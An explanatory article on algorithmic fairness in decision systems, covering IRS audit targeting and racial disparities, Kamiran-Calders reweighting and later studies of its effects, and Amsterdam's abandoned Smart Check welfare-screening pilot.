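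The weights also produce the second list. With g at $2,000, a fifth of people like Dan are worth auditing and have a weight of 38,000 each, while the rest have a weight of 2,000. Dan's score is therefore 7,600 / (7,600 + 1,600), or 83 percent. Cara's is 67 percent. Ann and Ben score zero because any errors they made would be too small to cover the cost of an audit.

Tax officials often judge audits by the no-change rate, the share that end without significant adjustment. This rate would average 15 percent for Ann and Ben and 65 percent for Cara and Dan, so auditing Ann and Ben looks far better even though it brings in only about a tenth of the money.

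### Predicting dollars shifts audits towards high incomes

*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison with real returns, using nearly 72,000 IRS audits of a random sample of taxpayers from 2010 to 2014. Ordinary audit records cover only returns that already looked suspicious, so they provide little information about everyone else. In the random sample, the share of people who understated their tax by more than $200 rises with income, and the average understatement is largest in the top tenth by income.

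The researchers trained each model on three quarters of the data and used it to select 0.644 percent of the remaining returns, equivalent to about 1,125,000 audits a year nationwide. The fairness constraints in the table apply between income deciles.

| Model | Revenue ($bn a year) | No-change rate | Cost to the IRS ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear classifier, close to the IRS's traditional method | 6.07 | 12.8% | 0.21 |
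| Random forest, any error over $200 | 3.05 | 3.5% | 0.08 |
| The same, with demographic parity | 2.75 | 8.0% | 0.07 |
| The same, with equal false negative rates | 0.69 | 12.4% | 0.15 |
| The same, with equalized odds | 0.53 | 13.6% | 0.15 |
| The same, with audit rates that never fall as income rises | 3.00 | 4.0% | 0.10 |
| Random forest, dollars | 10.22 | 23.3% | 0.50 |
| Perfect knowledge of the amounts | 29.40 | 0% | 0.33 |

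The random forest classifier does its assigned task very well, since almost every audit it selects finds an error. But its audits raise half as much money as the simpler method's, and it selects nobody in the top fifth of incomes. So few audits are available that only people whose errors are nearly certain are selected, and Black and colleagues suggest that errors are harder to predict among high earners. For example, 60 percent of a rich group might have errors without anyone's predicted chance of an error exceeding 70 percent. A poorer group with an error rate of 30 percent would then receive every audit if it contained enough people with a predicted chance of 97 percent.

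Adding fairness constraints to the classifier's training made the results worse. The two constraints on error rates cut revenue by more than three quarters and still left the top earners with too few audits. Demographic parity didn't produce equal audit rates, because the constraint applied to the model's yes-or-no predictions for all taxpayers, while the audits went only to the taxpayers it ranked highest. Requiring that no income group on the final list have a lower audit rate than the group below it cost only $50 million. But every group from the fourth income decile up then had the same audit rate, and the audits still missed most of the unpaid tax.

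Predicting dollars more than tripled the classifier's revenue, and audit rates rose with income almost as they would under perfect knowledge. The new target included the size of the error, which the old target had left out and the constraints had been used to compensate for. However, about 262,000 people a year with nothing significant to correct would face an audit, up from 39,000, and this burden would fall more on people with high incomes.

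The no-change rate is also flawed because when taxpayers don't answer an audit letter, the IRS generally disallows the item in question and records a change. Many of these letters concern the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to working people on low and middle incomes. One study that Black and colleagues cite found that up to 75 percent of EITC mail audits ended in a finding of noncompliance because the letter was undeliverable or the reply was missing or insufficient. Some of these taxpayers were probably entitled to the money, even though their audits were recorded as finding an error. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress, warns in *Tax Enforcement* that because the IRS plans audits partly from past results, it may end up selecting the kinds of people who don't reply. IRS research suggests that Black taxpayers are among those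 less likely to respond.

### How researchers estimated the racial disparity

The IRS doesn't collect data on race, so *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates the probability that each taxpayer is Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. The method starts with the odds for the whole population and multiplies them by how much more common each clue is among Black people than among others. About 12.2 percent of the population is Black, which gives odds of 0.14. If a taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname twice and the neighbourhood four times, the odds rise to 3.3 and the probability to 77 percent. This assumes that the three clues are independent within each racial group, which is not quite true.

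The researchers applied these probabilities to about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits, and estimated the gap in two ways. One estimate counts the person above as 77 percent Black and 23 percent non-Black when averaging audit rates. It understates the gap if Black taxpayers face more audits than non-Black taxpayers with the same probability. The other fits a straight line relating audit rates to the probabilities, and takes the difference between its values at 0 and 100 percent. It overstates the gap if, within each racial group, people with higher probabilities face more audits. Both conditions held among about 2.5 million taxpayers whom the researchers matched to North Carolina voter records, which list self-reported race.

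The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates, 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Inferring race from location alone gave similar results, as did voter records from six other states. Errors in the race estimates seem very unlikely to account for the whole disparity, although its exact size remains uncertain.

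Most of the gap came from people who claimed the EITC. By the lower estimate, the IRS audited about 3.0 percent of Black claimants and 1.0 percent of other claimants, while the gap among non-claimants was at most 0.18 percentage points. Black taxpayers also claim the credit more often, but in the main breakdown this accounted for only about a fifth of the total gap. Among unmarried men who claimed dependents, the gap was more than four percentage points.

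### Credit dollars or all dollars

Black claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) faced more audits than other claimants at every level of underreporting, so the total amount of unpaid tax doesn't explain the disparity. Elzayn and colleagues are confident that disparate treatment doesn't explain it either, because an automated program that doesn't use race selects most EITC returns.

The researchers then used the random audits to simulate selecting EITC claimants by two different targets, always choosing 1.45 percent of them, as the IRS had done. One target was the amount people overclaimed from the EITC and two other refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. The other was all underreported tax, including tax on hidden income.

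| Basis for selecting EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black | Audit rate, non-Black | Average underreporting per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

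Changing the target reversed the disparity. The largest underpayments come from people with substantial business income who hide so much of it that they appear poor enough for the EITC, and these people are disproportionately non-Black. Credit overclaims more often involve a child who doesn't meet the rules. Such errors are more common on Black taxpayers' returns, perhaps partly because an unmarried person generally can't claim a partner's child, even when helping to support that child. A credit's maximum value also limits how much someone can overclaim, but no such limit applies to hidden income.

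Both targets count dollars, so this is a different problem from the one Black and colleagues found. Elzayn and colleagues report evidence that the racial gap does not come from predicting the dollar amount of overclaimed credits rather than the chance of an overclaim. The no-change rate would not have revealed the problem, because about nine in ten returns on each predicted list contain some underreporting.

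A better target can still produce unequal audit rates. When audits are selected by predicted total underreporting, the audit rate for non-Black claimants is almost four times the rate for Black claimants, a wider ratio than selection by the true amounts would produce. When credits are the target, prediction also widens the gap, from 1.1 to about 1.8 percentage points. One possible reason is that official birth records more often lack the father's details for children whom Black taxpayers claim, which makes valid claims harder to confirm.

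### Audit costs and the duty to police credits

Audits of business income are expensive. Suppose a letter to Ann or Ben costs $20, while examining Cara costs $400 and examining Dan costs $800. Each dollar spent then brings in $40 from Ben, $18 from Ann, $10 from Dan and $7.50 from Cara. If the agency ranks audits by revenue per dollar spent, it will again choose the people with small errors.

Black and colleagues found the same pattern when they fixed the budget at $125 million instead of fixing the number of audits. Ranking returns by revenue per dollar spent concentrated the audits almost entirely on people with low incomes. With the dollar-predicting model, the estimated revenue was $21.1 billion, twice the revenue in the earlier table for a quarter of the cost. This is the best argument for cheap mail audits, but it probably overstates how much they bring in per dollar spent. The revenue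 figures come from research audits that check a return almost line by line, while the costs come from ordinary audits, many of which are little more than a letter. The calculation also leaves out the taxpayer's time and the hardship of waiting for a refund that the IRS has frozen.

Elzayn and colleagues estimate that auditing an EITC return costs $370 on average if it has substantial business income and $23 if it doesn't. Selecting returns for total underreporting instead of overclaimed credits would raise the share of audits with such income from 3 to 93 percent, and the average cost from about $33 to $345. The extra $312 would uncover about $4,200 more per audit. That is worth the money, but an agency that can't hire more examiners would have to audit fewer people.

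Congress and the White House also expect the IRS to limit improper credit payments. Cohn (2026), in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*, reports that the improper payment rate for refundable credits rose from 21.9 percent in 2024 to 26.5 percent in 2025, or about $28.1 billion. A Treasury advisory group found that outside pressure over such payments had influenced how IRS staff set the selection algorithms, according to the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024). But Elzayn and colleagues note that although federal law requires the IRS to measure improper payments, which takes some research audits, it doesn't fix the number of ordinary EITC audits or require the agency to put credits ahead of other unpaid tax. Audits under the broader target would still cover credit errors, since about 82 percent of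 the returns it selects contain an overclaim, although the average overclaim is $2,174, compared with $5,144 under the narrower one.

### What the IRS changed

In May 2023, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings supported the existence of a disparity. He stressed the "substantial uncertainty" in any estimate by race and said staff were studying a broader target. By September, the IRS (2023) had validated the study's general findings. It promised far fewer mail audits of refundable credits, changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and began testing two other ways of selecting EITC cases.

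The IRS cut EITC audits in fiscal 2024. However, *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), concludes that the agency still needed to define its process for reducing the racial disparity. The IRS had no results yet from its new models. It also planned nearly 2.5 times as many audits of people with incomes above $400,000 as it had started in an average year from 2019 to 2023, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *IRS increased audits of high income individuals during FY2024* (2025).

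These audits need experienced examiners, and the IRS has since lost many of them. TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) records a 25 percent fall in the agency's workforce and cuts to its supplemental funding. Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, September 2026) reported that audits still fell overwhelmingly on the highest and lowest earners, and that middle earners were the least likely to be audited.

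## Weights that remove the link between group and outcome

The tax researchers could switch to a better target because random audits had measured how much tax people really owed. But an employer automating part of its hiring often has only its own past decisions to learn from. If those decisions favoured men, a model that reproduces them accurately will favour men too. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes several ways to correct such data before training. The best known gives each past case a weight that depends on its group and its outcome. Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy had proposed these weights in *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009) to train an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a characteristic such as sex.

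### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Kamiran and Calders had legal as well as ethical motives. They cite the Australian Sex Discrimination Act of 1984, which also forbids treating people less favourably because of a characteristic that their sex generally shares. Deleting sex from the data does not satisfy a law like that, because decision trees trained without it can still discriminate. They measured discrimination as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, which is zero under demographic parity. When the model used US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, the difference between men and women was 16.5 percentage points with sex among the inputs and 16.7 without it. In Dutch census data on who held a prestigious job, deleting sex cut the difference from 34.9 to 17.9 points, which is still large.

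Some of the laws apply even when the groups differ. Male drivers have more accidents, but the European Court of Justice ruled in March 2011 that insurers could no longer charge women less. A developer might use the weights because the records reflect prejudice, or because the records are accurate but the law forbids decisions based on the group difference they show. The weights are calculated the same way in either case but have different consequences.

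### Ten job applicants

Suppose five women and five men apply for jobs, and the employer hires two of the women and four of the men. If sex and hiring were independent, the share of applicants who are both female and hired would be the share who are female times the share who are hired, or 50 percent × 60 percent = 30 percent. The actual share is 20 percent. The weight is the expected share divided by the observed one:

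w(s, c) = P(S = s) × P(C = c) / P(S = s and C = c),

where S is the group and C is the recorded outcome. For a woman who got a job, this gives 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5.

| | Applicants | Expected share | Observed share | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, hired | 2 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men, hired | 4 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 2 |

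In the weighted data, hired applicants make up 3 of the 5 units of weight for each sex, so the hiring rate is now 60 percent for both women and men, and it is still 60 percent overall. Resampling the cases until the four totals match the weighted totals has the same effect. Kamiran and Calders also describe a more intrusive correction that changes the records. Here it would relabel one rejected woman as hired and one hired man as rejected, choosing the two people whose scores were closest to the other outcome.

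Kamiran and Calders call the weights an instance of cost-sensitive learning, and the threshold formula gives the costs they imply. The weight on a positive is 2.25 times the weight on a negative for women and 0.375 times for men. If sex is one of the model's inputs, a threshold of 50 percent on the weighted scores is equivalent to thresholds of 31 percent for women and 73 percent for men on the original scores. Kamiran and Calders preferred to use sex only to calculate the weights and to leave it out of the decisions, partly because an employer might otherwise face a claim of reverse discrimination.

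The whole gap of 40 points in the example comes from the types of job that men and women applied for, which Kamiran and Calders list in their table but do not discuss. The three men and one woman who applied for board positions were all hired. In healthcare, the employer hired the only woman and one of the two men. The other three women applied for jobs in education, and none were hired. Where men and women applied for the same type of job, then, women did at least as well as men. The weights still remove the gap, which may be right if the employer steered women towards education but is harder to defend if the women chose freely and there were few vacancies. Kamiran and Calders accept that some differences have legitimate explanations, such as a driver's past accidents, but leave extending their method to future work.

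### The first experiments

The main experiment compared five ways of correcting the training data, using several standard classifiers and the census records of 48,842 people. The researchers always tested on unaltered records. All the corrections reduced the gap between men and women. The weights kept accuracy high, but relabelling and preferential sampling gave better combinations of accuracy and parity. Preferential sampling duplicates and deletes the cases closest to the decision boundary. With a decision tree, it cut the gap from 16.5 to 3.3 points and lowered accuracy from 86.05 to 84.3 percent.

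Kamiran and Calders also worked out what parity must cost. If a model agrees perfectly with the records and the overall share of favourable predictions has to stay the same, accuracy falls by at least

2 × (share of people in one group) × (share in the other) × (reduction in the gap).

For the ten applicants, the accuracy loss is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 40, or 20 points, because the model must reject a man the employer hired and accept a woman the employer rejected. Many of a real model's predictions are uncertain, and changing only the most uncertain ones reduces accuracy less. By their formula for imperfect models, random changes would have lowered the census tree's accuracy by about 4.2 points for the same reduction in the gap, compared with the actual loss of 1.75 points.

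Accuracy in these experiments means agreement with the records. When the records contain discrimination, part of the lost accuracy comes from the model not reproducing that discrimination. The researchers still wanted high accuracy, because any other standard would have required them to guess which records were wrong.

### Independence in the data, parity in the decisions

AIF360, a fairness toolkit from IBM, includes the method and describes its purpose as ensuring "fairness before classification". This guarantee covers only the weighted training data, in which group and outcome are independent. After a developer trains a model on those data and applies a threshold, the groups may still receive positive predictions at different rates.

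The two hypothetical groups from the first section, with scores of 10 or 60 percent and a threshold of 50 percent, show how much these can differ. The table assumes that group membership is an input and that the model fits the weighted data perfectly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 30% |
| Weight on positives | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Weight on negatives | 0.94 | 1.07 |
| Base rate in the weighted data | 25% | 25% |
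| A score of 10 percent becomes | 12.9% | 8.0% |
| A score of 60 percent becomes | 66.7% | 53.8% |
| Share flagged before and after | 20% | 40% |

The weights equalise the base rates exactly but change no decisions. At a threshold of 55 percent, the model would still flag 20 percent of A but nobody in B. The result depends on how many people in each group have scores near the threshold, which the formula for the weights doesn't take into account. Other methods constrain the predictions themselves, by turning the constraint into error costs that the algorithm keeps adjusting.

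The weights also miscalibrate the scores. In the table, scores of 66.7 percent in group A and 53.8 percent in group B both correspond to a true probability of 60 percent. Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting*, use weights for almost the opposite purpose, to give a prediction the same meaning in every group, so that Black and white patients classified as high-risk are equally likely to be ill. They point out that this rule and demographic parity cannot both hold when base rates differ. A developer therefore has to choose between them before calculating any weights.

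### Why the smaller group moves further

Write b for the overall base rate and b_g for the base rate in group g. The group's size cancels out of the formula, which leaves a weight of b / b_g on the group's positives and (1 − b) / (1 − b_g) on its negatives. If the model knows each person's group, the weights multiply that person's odds by the first weight divided by the second. This is the same as using Elkan's formula to move the score from a base rate of b_g to one of b. The weights therefore convert every score to what it would be if each group had the base rate of the whole population. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

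shift in log-odds = log(b / (1 − b)) − log(b_g / (1 − b_g)).

In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) show how these weights change a logistic regression that includes group membership. The model calculates a person's log-odds by adding a constant, an amount for their group and an amount for each other characteristic. The weights shift the log-odds of everyone in a group by the same amount, so only the constant and the group amount need to change. The log-odds fall for everyone in a group with an above-average base rate and rise for everyone in a group with a below-average one.

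The size of the shift depends on how far the group's base rate is from the overall rate, which is usually closer to the base rate of a larger group. Suppose a minority makes up 20 percent of the population and has a base rate of 13.5 percent, while everyone else has a base rate of 10 percent. The overall rate is then 10.7 percent, 2.8 points from the minority's rate and 0.7 points from the majority's. Weighting lowers the minority's log-odds by 0.26 and raises the majority's by 0.08. With a threshold of 50 percent on the weighted scores, a member of the minority needs a true probability of about 57 percent to be flagged, and a member of the majority needs about 48 percent.

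### A simulation with known probabilities

Ionescu and colleagues studied whom this shift harms. In real data it is hard to separate the effects of the weights from those of biased records, so they generated artificial people whose true probabilities they knew. Group A made up either 20 or 50 percent of the population. Its base rate was about 7, 10 or 13.5 percent, while group B's was always 10 percent. In each of these six conditions, they drew 10,000 people, trained models on 7,000 of them with and without the weights, and tested on the other 3,000. They repeated this 3,000 times with six classifiers: two versions of logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting (which builds many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) and a small neural network. The threshold was always 50 percent.

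When the groups had the same base rate, the weights had almost no effect. When the rates differed, the weights improved parity in logistic regression, as expected. The gap in positive predictions fell from 4.1 to 2.1 points when group A had the higher rate, and from 3.8 to 1.7 points when it had the lower rate. The gap in false negative rates fell from 10.3 to 2.1 points and from 15.8 to 2.6 points, respectively.

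The weights left about half the gap in positive predictions because they removed only about half the difference in log-odds between otherwise identical people. The simulation set that difference at 0.7, with group A higher. But the other characteristics predict the outcome so well that most people in either group are nearly certain to have it or not to have it, so the groups' base rates differ by only 0.34 in log-odds. Under the formula, the weights remove that 0.34, which leaves a difference of about 0.36 between otherwise identical people.

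The improvement in parity came at the expense of whichever group had the higher base rate.

| Size of the group with the higher base rate | Base rates | Shift in log-odds | Change in share flagged | Change in false negative rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the population | 13.5% against 10% | −0.26 | −1.5 points | +6.1 points | 82 |
| 50% | 13.5% against 10% | −0.16 | −0.9 points | +3.6 points | 48 |
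| 50% | 10% against 7% | −0.18 | −1.0 points | +5.3 points | 53 |
| 80% | 10% against 7% | −0.07 | −0.4 points | +2.0 points | 20 |

For the minority in the first row, the false negative rate rose from 30.7 to 36.8 percent, which accounts for 74 percent of the improvement in parity. The rest came from the majority, whose false negative rate fell by about 2 points. When the group with the higher base rate was the majority, only 15 percent of the improvement came from missing more of its cases. The rest came from the minority, whose false negative rate fell by 11.2 points, or about 78 fewer missed cases per 10,000 members. People who use the method usually hope for this kind of reduction in missed cases.

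Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in every condition and with every classifier. In a population of 10,000 like the one in the first row, the weights make the model miss about 16 more people in the minority and 17 fewer in the majority, so the changes almost cancel out. The weights change decisions only for people close to the threshold, where either decision is wrong about half the time. A developer who looked only at accuracy and parity would not notice the additional misses in the minority.

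In all six classifiers, the weights raised the false negative rate of a minority with the higher base rate, by between 3.9 points (gradient boosting) and 6.2 points (one of the logistic regressions). In the decision tree, the false negative rates of this minority and the majority differed by only 0.3 points without weights. With weights, the minority's rate was 4.3 points higher.

Kamiran and Calders designed the weights to equalise favourable decisions such as job offers. Developers in medicine now often use them to equalise false negative rates instead. In the simulation, when the records are accurate and a disease is more common in a minority, the weights make the model underestimate that minority's risk. Ionescu and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each group when the goal is equal error rates, although they didn't test this.

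### How far the simulation applies

The recorded labels in the simulation were all correct. If real records miss more cases in one group, as may happen with postpartum depression, the weights could correct that error rather than introduce a new one. The other characteristics in the simulation were unrelated to group membership, so a model could distinguish the groups only by using group as an input. Many hospitals have removed race from their models. Other inputs that correlate with race would then reflect part of the difference between groups, and the effects would be less predictable.

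Another important limit is the single threshold of 50 percent, which implies that a missed illness is no worse than a false alarm. Few doctors would accept that. At 10 percent, the same shift would probably cause fewer missed cases, because only about one in ten of the people near the threshold would have the illness. The researchers also tried only a few group sizes and base rates, left the classifiers mostly at their default settings, and did not study people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. The figure of 82 extra missed cases is therefore an illustration, not a forecast for any hospital. The direction of the effect is more certain, because it follows from the formula whenever the labels are accurate and the model uses group membership.

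Other ways of enforcing parity can have the same result. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls it "levelling down" when a model achieves parity by making some groups worse off, and demonstrates it with standard examples from AIF360 and Fairlearn, another popular toolkit. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) found levelling down in a system that warns university advisers about struggling students. When the system was made equally good at identifying struggling men and women, it classed a substantially larger share of struggling students as on track, so their advisers were not warned about them. A separate correction for residency removed a further 4 percent of international students from the warning list, although their risk had not changed.

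### Choosing weights by their measured effect

The Kamiran-Calders formula uses only the number of people in each group with each outcome. A developer can also try different weights and keep those that work. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on the simulation, did this with a genetic algorithm in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*. The algorithm starts with 20 random sets of weights, each with one weight between 0 and 2 for every combination of group and outcome. It trains a random forest with each set, measures the forest's predictive performance and fairness, then combines and randomly alters the best sets to produce the next 20. After 50 rounds, it has tried 1,000 sets.

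The researchers compared the evolved weights with Kamiran-Calders weights and equal weights on 11 datasets. They scored each method by the range and quality of the trade-offs it offered between performance and fairness. The evolved weights did significantly better than both alternatives on 10 datasets when the goals were accuracy and demographic parity, but on only two when the goals were accuracy and similar false negative rates. Kamiran-Calders weights were not significantly better than equal weights with either measure of fairness.

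This comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method. Kamiran-Calders weights represent a single compromise, and the researchers trained 1,000 models with them using different random seeds. The genetic algorithm tried 1,000 different compromises, so it covered a wider range. The researchers also used the test data to pick the best models from each method, which favours a method that produces more varied models. A developer deploying just one model would probably see a smaller advantage from the genetic algorithm.

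Searching for the best fairness score can also improve the score without helping the disadvantaged group. Saini and colleagues give an example with six people. At first, a model approves nobody in group A and three of the four people in group B. After reweighting, it still approves nobody in A and approves only one person in B. The gap in approval rates falls from 75 to 25 percentage points, and accuracy stays at four out of six.

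*IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids training hundreds of models by estimating the influence of each training example. It uses the slope and curvature of the loss to approximate how the model would change without that example, then adds up the effect on the errors in each group. It reduces the weight of examples whose removal would help the disadvantaged group relative to the other. An optimisation step finds the smallest total reduction that meets a fairness target and a limit on lost performance. Two people in the same group with the same outcome can therefore have different weights, which is impossible under the Kamiran-Calders formula.

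The researchers compared IFFair with several earlier methods. One is a close relative of Kamiran-Calders weights that makes all four combinations of group and outcome count equally. Like Kamiran-Calders weights, these joint weights remove the link between group and outcome, but they also give the two outcomes equal total weight. Here are some of the results for a small neural network.

| Data | Gap in positive predictions, no correction | Gap, joint weights | Gap, IFFair | Accuracy, no correction | Accuracy, joint weights | Accuracy, IFFair |
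|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 19.3 points | 20.2 | 17.3 | 84.2% | 80.3% | 84.1% |
| Passing a law exam, by sex | 3.9 points | 4.6 | 2.9 | 90.6% | 77.1% | 90.7% |
| Use of health care, by race | 11.6 points | 8.7 | 7.1 | 85.2% | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| Reoffending, by race | 16.0 points | 3.7 | 8.4 | 62.0% | 59.2% | 61.7% |

On the income and law exam data, the joint weights made group and outcome independent in training, but the gap in the model's predictions still grew. The joint weights probably reduce accuracy partly because they balance the outcomes, which Kamiran-Calders weights don't do. IFFair reduced the gap on all four datasets with hardly any loss of accuracy, but by only 2 points on the income data.

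With the neural network, IFFair had the best result in 14 of 28 comparisons across seven datasets and four measures of fairness, and the joint weights were best in most of the others. On the income data, the joint weights nearly halved the average difference in error rates between men and women, from 20.2 to 10.9 points, while IFFair reduced it to 14.2. On the reoffending data, a developer with a strict limit on the gap in positive predictions might prefer the joint weights, which left less than half the gap that IFFair did but lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points more.

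## Amsterdam's welfare check: reweighting tested on real applicants

Ionescu and colleagues could tell whom the weights harmed because the people in their data were synthetic. The city of Amsterdam applied the same kind of weights to Smart Check, a model that screened real welfare applications, and piloted it on nearly 1,600 applicants in 2023. Smart Check had looked fair in the city's earlier tests, but in the pilot its mistakes disproportionately affected Dutch citizens and women, and the city abandoned it.

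### What the model had to learn

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every application for benefits and sends the suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit a home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city adviser in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025). The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening. It wanted fewer investigations and a larger share ending in rejection, and it expected to save €2.4 million a year.

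The model scored each application on 15 features, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out nationality, sex and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department but were not automatically rejected. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether the case deserved an investigation, another carried it out and a third made the decision.

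The labels came from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, had access to the model. Its analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, says the city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. The label is also much broader than fraud, which an advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates put at about 3 percent of applications. As with ordinary tax audits, the records covered only people who had already aroused suspicion. More than half the training cases were labeled investigation-worthy, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the people they screened.

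### Which wrongful flags to count

*The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) helps developers choose a fairness measure through a series of questions. If a flag can hurt people, the handbook recommends comparing false positives across groups. A developer can divide the number of false positives in each group by the number of people in the group, the number flagged (the false discovery rate) or the number with nothing wrong (the false positive rate). The Smart Check team divided by everyone in the group to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought using the false discovery rate would focus too narrowly on efficiency.

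Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first version of the model. The last two rows follow from the others.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
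| False negative rate | 56% | 41% |
| Base rate | 47% | 60% |

Among applicants whose applications had nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants were far more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants. However, flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The share of applications with something wrong is so high that the figures probably describe past investigations rather than ordinary applicants.

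The city also ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. On the city's measure, the model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch people than Dutch people, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often than women. The team measured the caseworkers' errors too, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants, and women more often than men.

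The city's measure equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group with nothing wrong, so equalising it across groups with different base rates gives blameless people unequal chances of being flagged. At the base rates in the table, wrongly flagging 15 percent of each group would mean a false positive rate of about 28 percent for Dutch applicants and 37 percent for the others. The choice of measure would have mattered much less in daily use than it did in tests on old investigations, because well over 90 percent of ordinary applicants in either group probably have nothing wrong, which makes the two measures nearly equal.

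All the error rates also depend on the labels, which may not have been reliable here. The handbook tells developers to ask whether they trust their labels, and says that for most datasets the answer is yes. If investigators had been quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some recorded hits were really false positives, and the model wrongly flagged more people in that group than the table suggests.

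### Weights by nationality

The developers knew that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias, so they reweighted the training data. Among investigation-worthy cases, they gave people with a Western nationality more weight and people with a non-Western nationality less. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. The Kamiran-Calders formula gives weights in these directions when the non-Western group has the higher rate of investigation-worthy cases.

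Nationality was not an input, so reweighting could change scores only by changing how the model used the 15 features. It therefore also lowered the scores of Dutch citizens whose assets, addresses and earlier benefits resembled those of non-Western applicants.

In the city's tests, the weights made the shares of Western and non-Western applicants whom the model wrongly flagged almost equal, as the city wanted. They also closed most of the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The gap between men and women remained, since the city had not tried to correct it. But the false discovery rates of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants moved much further apart.

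The first model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for other people, and Lighthouse Reports found that the weights widened this gap. The city later said that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. Retraining changes how much every feature counts, so it can raise the scores of a group the developers overlooked, and they can detect this only by measuring that group's errors.

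Ionescu and colleagues recommend reweighting when positive predictions should be equally likely in every group and there is evidence that one group receives too many and another too few. Amsterdam met these conditions only partly. It wanted equal shares of wrongful flags rather than equal shares of flags, and its check on the caseworkers had found more wrongful flags for Dutch applicants.

### Which criteria cannot hold together

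A short calculation explains why closing one gap can open another. Write p for a group's base rate. The model correctly flags a share p × (1 − false negative rate) of the group and wrongly flags a share (1 − p) × false positive rate. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, so there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong flags for each correct one. Putting these together gives

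false positive rate = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − precision) / precision) × (1 − false negative rate).

For the Dutch applicants in the table, this is 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44, or 26 percent, and for the non-Dutch applicants it is 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59, or 44 percent. If a developer gave both groups the same precision and false negative rate, the first factor would still be 67 percent higher for non-Dutch applicants, so their false positive rate would be too.

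When base rates differ, two groups cannot have equal precision, equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates all at once, unless every flag is right or every flag is wrong. Any two of these can be equal if the third differs. The city's measure and the false positive rate also cannot both be equal across groups, unless the model has no false positives. The city's measure equals the share flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate, so a model that equalises both the city's measure and the false discovery rate must flag the groups at the same rate.

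Lighthouse Reports goes too far in saying that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. The conflict concerns exact equality between groups, and a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. A perfect model would have no gaps in its error rates, although it would still flag the groups at different rates. But the weights added no information that could have made Smart Check more accurate. They mostly changed whom it flagged, which did involve a trade-off between definitions of bias.

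### The pilot

Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the city's register lists it as April to July. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The number of investigations rose instead of falling, and the share that found something was about the same as under the caseworkers.

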